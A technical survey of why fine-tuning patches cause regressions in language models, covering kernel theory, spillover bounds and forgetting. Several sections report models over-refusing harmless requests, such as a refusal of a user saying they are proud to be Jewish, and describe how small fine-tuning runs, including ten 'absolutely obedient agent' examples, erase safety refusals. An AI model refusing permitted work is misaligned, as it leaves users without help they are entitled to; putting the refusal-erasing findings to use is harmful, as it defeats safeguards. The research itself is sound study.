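How often models refuse harmless requests now depends heavily on the model and on the requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them from earlier generations. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 40.70% for Airavata, an Indian model of the same size. The DeepSeek model gave harmful replies to 29.71% of the harmful prompts, and Airavata, despite its many refusals, still did so for 11.70%. Qwen-2.5-7B had both rates below 1%. Across the 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), unlike in the earlier OR-Bench comparison. Safety training can raise over-refusal in a given model, as Lu and colleagues observed, but the final model can still do well at both tasks.

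Al Hasan and Biswas quote a refusal of a prompt very similar to "I love Islam". When a user wrote, "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish," Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people, its highest rate for any group.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six major commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that the models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests. Refusals are also uncommon in everyday use. On 100,000 prompts sampled from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra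 and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, and some of the refused prompts may have been harmful. Beam did answer fewer harmless requests on subjects close to harm, but this caution did not carry over to ordinary requests. A learned shortcut of refusing sensitive subjects would produce the same pattern, and an average over everyday prompts would hide it.

Specialists work in those sensitive areas all the time. Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The prompts in a set differ only in their target, which is first an ordinary human protein, then one from a dangerous pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They ran the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and since a third of the prompts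 concerned harmless human proteins, it must have refused at least four-fifths of those.

Another measure subtracts each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the sensitive prompts. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six other models refused more prompts overall.

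Some such refusals may come from separate filters that companies put in front of their models, rather than from the models' training. On a control set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, every refusal that Weidener and colleagues got from Anthropic's models came from a content filter. They suspect that the service, more than the models' parameters, also explains Anthropic's refusals in the main test. A filter can also learn a shortcut, but its errors don't show that a patch has damaged the model behind it.

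The same uncertainty applies to the highest recent refusal rates. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate environments in text, not whether they refuse. Four of the 20 models refused items, and all four were Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 41% of their items, Claude Opus 5 refused 64% and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Anthropic's cyber-misuse classifiers, which are separate from the models, produced the blocks on cyber grounds.

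### Contrasting examples as a remedy

One remedy in the toy classifier is to add examples that share the patch's wording but need a different answer, though one such example may not be enough. With two plain neutral sentences for every "I love Islam", Repair A still has the lower total loss (1.90 against 2.11). With three, the shortcut again has the lower loss (2.27 against 2.69). These numbers apply only to the toy, but contrasting examples can be outweighed in real training sets too.

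Something like this may have happened when Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to their training data of 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. The share of XSTest prompts answered rose only from 66% to 74% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 79% to 84% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even though both had trained on those prompts. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which were not in the training data, the Qwen model improved from 34% to 53%, the Llama model stayed at 59%, and the smallest model fell from 72% to 69%.

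The same 250 prompts helped much more when used in a separate stage before the safety training. In that stage, Lu and colleagues trained the models' middle layers to represent the harmless prompts differently from 500 harmful ones. After the usual safety training, both larger models answered 93% of the XSTest prompts. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Qwen answered 71% and Llama 85%. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell by no more than two percentage points. Reply quality fell somewhat, since a model judge chose these two models' replies over those of models given only the usual safety training about 46% of the time.

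Xue and colleagues tried to choose better examples. They turned their rewritten requests, which keep the innocent parts of the harmful ones, into 248 training examples with helpful answers. For comparison they used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The results for the Llama 3 model were:

| | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
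|---|---|---|---|
| School maths questions refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench, hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A few hundred well-chosen examples helped far more here than 22,000 generic ones. The generic examples nearly eliminated refusals of plainly harmless maths questions, but the model still refused most of the close look-alikes and let more harmful requests through. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose from 8% to 25%.

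However, this comparison makes the matched examples look better than they are, because the baseline model was so badly broken that it refused 96% of school maths questions. Lu and colleagues got nothing like that from a similar number of Alpaca examples. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misjudge a careful partial answer. Their more convincing result compares different sets of matched examples. When they replaced the close rewrites with looser ones, refusals of general requests went back up from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the model answered fewer harmful requests. The examples have to closely resemble the harmful ones to be fully effective at reducing unwanted refusals, but the closer the resemblance, the more they seem to weaken the refusals that the developer wanted.

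A more basic difficulty, according to Khani and Ribeiro, is that people usually can't think of all the boundaries of a concept in advance. They point out that even test sets written by experts are small, expensive and incomplete. The toy classifier shows what can happen when a boundary is missed. Suppose the patch contains "I'm Muslim" and "I love Islam", both correctly labelled. Training can keep Repair B and raise the score for "love" from 2 to 6. The classifier then labels both sentences correctly, with an average loss of 0.12, far below Repair A's 0.55. But if "admire" gives positive a score of 2, as "love" did before the patch, the label for "I admire Islam" changes from positive to neutral, because the contrasting example taught the classifier an exception only for "love" and left the shortcut in place.

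An incomplete list of contrasting examples can still help, although the objection rules out a complete one. The 248 rewritten requests reduced refusals of maths questions, which they don't resemble, and the separate training stage improved answers to OR-Bench prompts that Lu and colleagues had never used. A program can also do part of the search for examples, though someone still has to label what it finds. In the battery and skin experiment, CoAlign produced reviews without the bias by searching for disagreements between the models, so nobody had to think of them.

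## Why changing one answer changes others

In the toy classifier, the shortcut broke "I love Islam" because that sentence and "I'm Muslim" both used the score for a religious word. A real language model processes all sentences with largely the same parameters, so a gradient step that corrects one answer can change any other answer, even when the patch contains no misleading pattern.

### One gradient step

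Let $f(x)$ be a single number that the model computes for an input $x$, such as the score for neutral. The developer takes one gradient step on a patch example $x$, which shifts the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L(x)$ is the loss on that example. If the step is small, the output on some other input $x'$ changes by about

$$f_{\text{new}}(x')-f_{\text{old}}(x')\approx-\eta\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

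The gradient $\nabla f(x')$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the output on $x'$, and $\nabla L(x)$ does the same for the loss on the patch example. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

With a single output, the parameters affect the loss only through $f(x)$. So $\nabla L(x)$ equals $\ell'(x)\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\ell'(x)$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. The change on $x'$ is then

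$$-\eta\;\ell'(x)\,K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

Researchers call $K$ the neural tangent kernel. It is large when two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way.

Take an invented model with two parameters. On "I'm Muslim", neutral's score has the gradient (2, 1), and the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the score rises, so the gradient of the loss is (−2, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters shift by (0.2, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.5. Other sentences change as follows:

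| Sentence | Gradient of neutral's score | Compared with (2, 1) | Change in neutral's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marco goes to the mosque" | (2, 1) | aligned | +0.5 |
| "The plot made no sense" | (1, −2) | orthogonal | 0 |
| "The hotel was all right" | (−2, −1) | opposed | −0.5 |
| "I love Islam" | (2, −1) | partly aligned | +0.3 |

The developer wants the first change because it extends the correction to a sentence outside the patch. The same mechanism causes the last change. A patch that changed no other output would correct only the exact sentences it contains.

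A change in scores causes a regression only if it changes which label scores highest. If positive leads neutral by 2 on "I love Islam", the label stays positive when neutral's score rises by 0.3, but a lead of only 0.2 would be lost. Jin and Ren (2024) report a real case of such a narrow lead in *What Will My Model Forget?*. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a Google model that writes out its answers, to correct one multiple-choice question about research methods. Afterwards, the model no longer labelled "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates.

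On the research question, the correction lowered the score of "not" by 3.38 and the score of "duplicates" by 3.78. This did no harm, because neither word was a plausible answer. On the weight-loss pair, the same scores fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, about a tenth as much. But "duplicates" had led "not" by just 0.07, so its larger drop left it 0.07 behind.

### A least-squares example

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the problem with linear regression, where the effect of every training point can be calculated exactly. Their model has a vector $\theta$ of three weights, and its answer to an input $x$ is $\theta\cdot x$. The original data is a single point, [0, 1, 1], with the answer 2.

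Infinitely many weight vectors fit a single training point. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution, because each step adds a multiple of the training input. The weights therefore have the form $c\,[0,1,1]$. The model's output on the training input is $2c$, which must equal the target of 2, so $c=1$ and the weights are [0, 1, 1]. This model outputs 1 for [0, 0, 1], even though it was never trained on that input.

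The new concept covers inputs whose first two entries are equal. It comes with one training point, [1, 1, 0], whose answer is also 2. The original model answers 1, which is the error to correct. Training on both points gives weights of the form

$$\theta=a\,[0,1,1]+b\,[1,1,0]=[\,b,\;a+b,\;a\,]$$

Fitting the original point requires $2a+b=2$, and fitting the concept point requires $a+2b=2$, so $a=b=\tfrac23$ and the weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. The answer to [0, 0, 1] has moved from 1 to 2/3, although neither training point used that input. If the user now states that the answer to [0, 0, 1] is 0, the only weights that fit all three points are [0, 2, 0].

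| Training | Weights | Answer to [0, 1, 1] | Answer to [1, 1, 0] | Answer to [0, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point only | [0, 1, 1] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept point only (local model) | [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Original point, then concept point alone | [1/2, 3/2, 1] | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both points together | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Both points, plus 0 for [0, 0, 1] | [0, 2, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 |

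The third row, which is not in Khani and Ribeiro's example, helps to explain the fourth. In this model the gradient of an answer is the input, so $K$ is the inner product of two inputs. The concept point has an inner product of 0 with [0, 0, 1] and of 1 with the original point. Fine-tuning on the concept point alone leaves the answer to [0, 0, 1] at 1 but raises the original answer from 2 to 2.5. Training on both points brings that answer back to 2 by moving the weights back along [0, 1, 1], which also lowers the third weight. The change on [0, 0, 1] is therefore a side effect of preserving the original answer. Something similar could explain why Ribeiro and Lundberg's template patch hurt performance on PAWS so much even though original examples were mixed into it.

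In this example, the change from 1 to 2/3 brings the answer slightly closer to 0, which the user says is correct. But the weights [1, 1, 1] would fit the two training points just as well. If those were the true weights, the right answer would be 1, and the same change would make the answer worse. We can't tell from the original and concept data which is the case.

### How many extra labels a repair takes

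Khani and Ribeiro prove two upper limits on the number of extra labels users must supply in this linear setting. Each limit is a count of directions in the space of inputs. In the example, the concept contains inputs of the form $[s,s,t]$. Its training data covers the direction [1, 1, 0] but leaves [0, 0, 1] unobserved.

Proposition 1 concerns one concept and the original data. It assumes that the true answer doesn't depend on the concept's unobserved directions, which makes the local model right throughout the concept. The global model can still disagree with it. The number of disagreements that users have to settle is at most

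$$\dim\Big(\operatorname{proj}_{S_0}\big(U\cap(U\cap S_0)^{\perp}\big)\Big)$$

where $U$ is the set of unobserved directions and $S_0$ the set of directions that the original data covers. The symbol ∩ picks out what two sets share, ⊥ means "at right angles to", proj is the shadow that one set casts on another, and dim counts independent directions.

An unobserved direction needs a label only if it partly overlaps with the original data. If the data covers the direction completely, the global model's answer there is already fixed, and training never gives any weight to a direction at right angles to all the data. The direction [0, 0, 1] partly overlaps with [0, 1, 1], so the limit is one label. One is enough, since with the weights [0, 2, 0] the global model answers every input $[s,s,t]$ with $2s$, as the local model does.

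Proposition 2 extends the count to several concepts. Labels that repair one concept add to the data that every other concept must be compatible with, and can cause new conflicts. The proposition therefore compares each concept's unobserved directions with everything the other concepts could cover, including inputs they have no training points for yet, and adds up the results. The sum is finite, so users can't keep breaking and repairing each other's concepts forever.

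Both propositions assume labels without errors, answers that are linear in the input, more features than training points, and training that finds the minimum-norm solution. They don't measure how much damage a disagreement does before someone finds it. The limit may also be too high to reassure anyone, since a concept with 500 unobserved directions that all partly overlap with the original data could need 500 further labels. The count is also hard to apply to text, because sentences about religion don't form a flat subspace with a known number of directions.

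### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, ask how little a patch can change elsewhere, and their result covers nonlinear models. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output on some chosen set of inputs:

$$\text{Spill}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2\,\big]$$

This counts every change, whether it breaks an answer or improves one, so spillover is a broader notion than interference.

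The gradients at the patch examples span a set of directions in which training can first move the parameters. Awasthi and colleagues call this set the fine-tuning tangent space. They then look at how strongly a movement inside it affects the chosen inputs. The overlap $\gamma$ is a lower limit on that effect: every movement of length 1 in the tangent space changes the outputs there by at least $\gamma$ (as a root mean square, to a first approximation). Their main theorem, with the outputs on their usual scale, is

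$$\text{Spill}\;\ge\;c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $\|r_0\|$ is the size of the errors on the patch examples before fine-tuning, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a movement of length 1 can change the patch outputs, and $c$ is a constant.

The proof shows that, in the linear case, the parameters have to move by at least $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$ to correct errors of size $\|r_0\|$. This movement lies in the tangent space, so it changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$ times its length. In the least-squares example, the error on the concept point is 1 and $\sigma_{\max}$ is $\sqrt2$, so the weights have to move by at least 0.71. The overlap with the original point is also 0.71, so the original answer has to change by at least $0.71 \times 0.71 \approx 0.5$. It changes by exactly 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. The overlap with [0, 0, 1] is zero, so its answer doesn't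 change.

In a nonlinear model, the tangent space rotates as the parameters change, and the outputs no longer change linearly. Awasthi and colleagues show that both effects shrink with the square of the initial error, so if that error is small enough, they can't cancel the spillover. The theorem also requires squared loss, gradient descent in small steps that ends with a perfect fit, gradients that change smoothly, and patch examples whose gradients are independent.

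Keeping the total change in a model's parameters small doesn't prevent spillover. Methods that limit weight changes can avoid unnecessary movement, but fitting the new labels completely still requires some minimum change. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a linear model and two small neural networks. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the labels of a few examples from A and fine-tuned on those. With 32 relabelled examples, as the populations went from sharing none of their six main directions to sharing all six, the mean squared change on B rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in a network with one attention layer. Penalising parameter movement greatly reduced that movement, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large.

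They also moved B further from A, and spillover grew. They conclude that distance between inputs doesn't explain spillover. The experiment does show that distance doesn't prevent spillover, but they increased the distance by giving B larger inputs. In a linear model, any given shift in the weights changes the output more when the inputs are larger, so part of the growth is due to input size.

The theorem is strongest for very small patches, because $\gamma$ depends on the least affected direction in the tangent space and each extra example can only lower it. The guaranteed spillover can also be tiny. For linear regression on inputs spread evenly over $d$ directions, Awasthi and colleagues' formula makes this spillover proportional to $m/d$ times the average squared error that $m$ patch examples correct. With 32 examples and 10,000 directions, $m/d$ is about 0.3%. They suggest that overlap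 might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly, but they tested no large language model and say the explanation needs more evidence.

### Replies that a patch never mentions

A model that writes text has a probability for every possible reply, so a patch can also change the chances of replies that nobody trained on. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into three factors:

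$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

The left side is the change in the log-probabilities for an input $x'$ after a training step on input $x$ with reply $y$. $G$ is the push from the patch example, the model's probabilities minus the desired ones. $K$ is the kernel again, now a table with one entry for each pair of possible outputs, and it determines how the push changes the scores for $x'$. $A$ turns these changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, accounting for the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The formula covers one label or one word piece, and the effect of a longer reply is the sum of the effects of its pieces.

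The classifier gave "I'm Muslim" probabilities of 0.70 for negative, 0.20 for neutral and 0.10 for positive. Training it to answer neutral starts with a gradient of (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) on the three output scores. Once the probability of neutral reaches 0.90, the neutral entry of the gradient is only −0.10. Smaller gradients change the weights less, so the patch causes most of its spillover early, while the model is still wrong.

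Ren and Sutherland tested this account on six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 requests with good replies and measured the probabilities of other replies after every 100 examples. At first, paraphrases of the good reply became slightly more likely, as the formula predicts for outputs with a large $K$. Later they became less likely, because the push had weakened and the trained reply took up more of the total probability. Random strings of words became less likely from the start.

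During fine-tuning, the model also became steadily more likely to answer one training request with a good reply to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models sometimes answer a question with material from a different one. The kernel's measure of similarity also differed from a reader's judgement. All replies written by ChatGPT scored as similar to each other, however different their meaning.

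Training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply causes another kind of spillover. Direct preference optimization, a common method for such pairs, lowers the probability of the rejected reply. If that reply was already unlikely, most of the other replies lose probability too, and the most likely one gains it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In an invented example, a model gives four replies probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is rejected. One large training step (a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores) changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second reply loses six percentage points even though it wasn't rejected, while the rejected reply loses less than one.

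In their experiments, the log-probability of the text formed by choosing the most likely word at each point rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while almost every other reply they tracked became less likely. They reduced the effect by first training the model on both the rejected and preferred replies, which made the rejected ones less unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of preference training, ChatGPT preferred the model's replies to those of the ordinary version 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, extends the analysis to reinforcement learning.

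### Features that share directions

The kernel measures how much two inputs overlap, but it doesn't explain why a question about research methods should overlap with one about losing weight. The reason may be how networks store information. The model turns each piece of text into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A feature is a property of the text, such as being about religion, that corresponds to a direction among these vectors. A model can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features occur in any one text.

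If fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer, the link to the kernel is exact because, as Jin and Ren note, the gradient for that layer is the vector that enters it. In an invented two-dimensional example, religion has the direction (1, 0) and medicine has (0.6, 0.8). A patch adds (1, 0) to the weights for "neutral", which raises its score by 1 for religious text and by 0.6 for medical text. If medicine had the direction (0, 1), the score for medical text wouldn't change.

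Large models have more room for separate features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in size, so a patch to one feature would move any particular other feature by less than 2%. But a model's features may not point in random directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes small artificial models in which features that rarely occur together overlapped, while features that often occur together did not. If two independent features each occur in 1% of texts, about 2% of texts contain exactly one of them, but only 0.01% contain both. A model can usually tell rare features apart by context, so overlap between them does little harm. If large models behave in the same way, a patch on one subject could change answers on another that no reader would connect with it. That would fit the weight-loss example, although Jin and Ren did not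 examine its features.

Two papers apply this idea to what models forget during later training. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) argues that features compete for limited room, and it explains forgetting through what happens to individual features. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) argues that an update that strengthens one direction may disturb another that overlaps with it. The second paper studies this in an artificial setting with features fixed in advance, because nobody knows the full list of features in realistic data. For the same reason, developers can't yet reliably trace a regression in a deployed model to a particular pair of overlapping features.

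### From linear theory to large networks

The one-step formula holds for any smooth model if the step is small enough. But a patch takes many steps, and using the starting gradients to predict the final model requires two more conditions, which Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) give in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The output has to change roughly in proportion to the change in the parameters, and the gradients have to stay about the same throughout training.

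Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often met the conditions when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, for example by adding "It was [great/terrible]" to a review. The kernel did well only with such prompts, not when the researchers put a new classifier on top of the model. The linear account is therefore more trustworthy when the task used for a patch is close to what the model already does.

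Many developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, which changes the formula. Early in training, Adam uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the two-parameter model above, the shift would be (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.2, 0.1). Neutral's score on the orthogonal sentence, "The plot made no sense", would then fall by 0.1 instead of staying the same.

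In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of fine-tuned models with those of their linear versions. They trained RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, to classify sentiment in film reviews. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.54, which is about the gap when the fine-tuned model gives a label 99% and the linear version gives it 55%. A penalty on parameter movement reduced that movement from 2.52 to 0.34 and the gap to 0.43, with almost no change in accuracy (91.6% and 91.2%). On a grammatical acceptability task, the gap without a penalty was only 0.21. The linear version can therefore predict the direction of a change fairly well but still be far off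 on its size.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes recent evidence that language model fine-tuning is close to the linear regime, but also that linearised networks lack real networks' strong ability to learn new features. A patch that teaches the model a new distinction changes the gradients, so the kernel from before the patch no longer describes the model.

Predicting individual regressions is a harder test, with mixed results. In the linear approximation, each change on an old example is a fixed multiple of the change on the patched one. This rule holds exactly for the least-squares model. The answer to the concept point rose by 1, and the answer to the original point rose by half as much, because the inner product between the two points is 1 and the concept point's inner product with itself is 2. For a large model, computing the true kernel takes too much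 compute, so Jin and Ren trained a small substitute to estimate the multiple from the two texts. It worked reasonably well on BART0, a model with 400 million parameters, but failed on FLAN-T5. A second method, which skipped the scores and predicted directly which examples the model would forget, worked better in most of their settings. The failure is evidence against the simplified substitute more than against the kernel itself, which they couldn't test at that scale, but the substitute is the only practical version for a developer with a large model.

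The theory can still help a developer judge when a patch is likely to do little harm. Spillover onto an input is small when its gradient is nearly orthogonal to those of the patch examples. It is also small when the patch corrects only a small error, because the resulting update is small. Even a sizeable change in score does no damage where the right answer has a large lead. A developer can also try to reduce the overlap before patching. Lu and colleagues studied over-refusal by applying Ren and Sutherland's formula to the first word piece of the reply. According to the formula, their separate training stage should reduce $K$ between harmless and harmful prompts before refusal training starts. The formula would therefore predict the drop in over-refusal that they observed in the two larger models.

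## Loss of behaviour learned from the original data

Much of the forgetting that a patch causes can happen before the model has learned the new material, and some of it is reversible.

### Hidden or erased

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew which facts it had seen. The model read biographies of 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them with almost 100% accuracy. When it was then trained on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

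The 150 steps didn't erase the facts. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining couldn't have supplied. It answered nearly all of them correctly. Even after the model had finished learning about the new people, the same procedure brought accuracy back to 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, because the model still stores the facts but no longer produces them when asked.

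They report a similar result for safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals restored the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because the score covers only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well. Xue and colleagues showed that this can easily happen.

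Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain why a model can fail to recall facts it still stores. They taught a model two sets of biographies, A and B, after splitting the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two halves, one for each set. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

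The collapse happens because early fine-tuning shifts the model's internal vectors for all the old facts in a common direction, which raises the scores of all the new answers. Suppose a model scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Paris 2 for someone from Boston, and fine-tuning on Europeans adds 4 to every European city. Paris now scores highest, with 6, but Boston is still ahead of Denver, so removing the shift restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the old facts' scores, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, a lasting loss caused by changes specific to each fact.

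The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales each vector to a fixed length. When the vectors share a large component, rescaling shrinks the component that identifies each individual fact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, this shared shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. A developer who stops training a patch early to limit the damage may therefore stop when the damage is greatest.

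When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall declined gradually instead of collapsing. The religion patch looks more like the first case, since all its examples are labelled "neutral". A shared shift towards "neutral" would explain why the classifier might mislabel a film review, although Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, not classifiers.

The recovery is also less certain in a model trained on real text. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they used real products and their manufacturers instead, recall of the old facts did not recover. The kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing the largest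 direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also made the model lose some of the new facts.

If a model still stores the right answer but gives a wrong one, that counts as a regression because the user still gets a wrong answer, though it is easier to repair than a lost answer. Measured forgetting also depends on the choice of test items. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) separates lost knowledge, measured on fresh examples, from lost memorisation of the old training examples, and notes that the two can move in opposite directions. A model tested only on its old training examples can therefore seem to forget badly while it improves on fresh ones.

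### Forecasting what a patch will break

Jin and Ren's attempts in 2024 to predict which old examples a correction would break had mixed results. Much of the later work asks an easier question, which is how much a model will forget in total. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the answer depends on how far the model's outputs move on the new task. They measure this by the KL divergence

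$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to reply $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and large if the new model makes the old one's favourite replies unlikely. In an invented example, a request has two acceptable replies, A and B, and a wrong one, C:

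| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C (wrong) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Patch that keeps A and B in proportion | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Patch trained on B alone | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.04 |

Both patches cut the error rate from 30% to 2%, but the second changes the model far more.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry and tool use. They trained some with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given replies, and others with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the successful ones more likely. At equal skill on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less on six unrelated benchmarks. A curve fitted to the models' divergence from the original accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting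 among the language models, and for 96% in a toy task with images of digits. In the toy task, they also computed the correct labels that kept this divergence as small as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that how far the model moves from the original matters more than the training method.

Later papers found a less consistent link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which means divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another, though each correlation comes from just six runs. High divergence therefore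 suggests forgetting but doesn't reliably predict it. Divergence is also a single number for the whole model, so the developer of the religion classifier can't use it to decide whether to recheck film reviews or sentences like "I love Islam".

### How serious the loss is

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that supervised fine-tuning does less harm than is commonly believed. In their experiments, a smaller learning rate removed much of the loss in general ability, with comparable performance in the target domain. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that models consistently forgot a substantial amount when they learned new skills through supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in maths. They tried many training settings and compared the best results of each method, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the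 forgetting.

The two findings are partly compatible. Lin and colleagues ask whether supervised fine-tuning can be made mild, while Shenfeld and colleagues ask whether it is worse than reinforcement learning at equal skill, and both could be true. Lin and colleagues also concede that none of the methods they tried removed the trade-off completely. The size of the loss that remains after a well-tuned run is still in dispute.

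Results on safety vary much more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all the parameters of a Llama 3 model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests it complied with to 75.4%. Two specially aligned versions, which had complied with none of these requests before, complied with 85.7% and 59.6% afterward. The same training weakened two other learned skills far less, so refusal seems unusually fragile.

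Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found no such uniform collapse. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on harmless tasks and kept the version of each that was most accurate on its task, as a developer would. They then sent it 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged harmful:

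| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two most alarming figures, 48.7 and 35.8, probably overstate how often the models gave harmful answers. The multiple-choice task trained the models to reply with a single letter, and they often replied the same way to harmful requests. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious problem but a different one from giving harmful answers.

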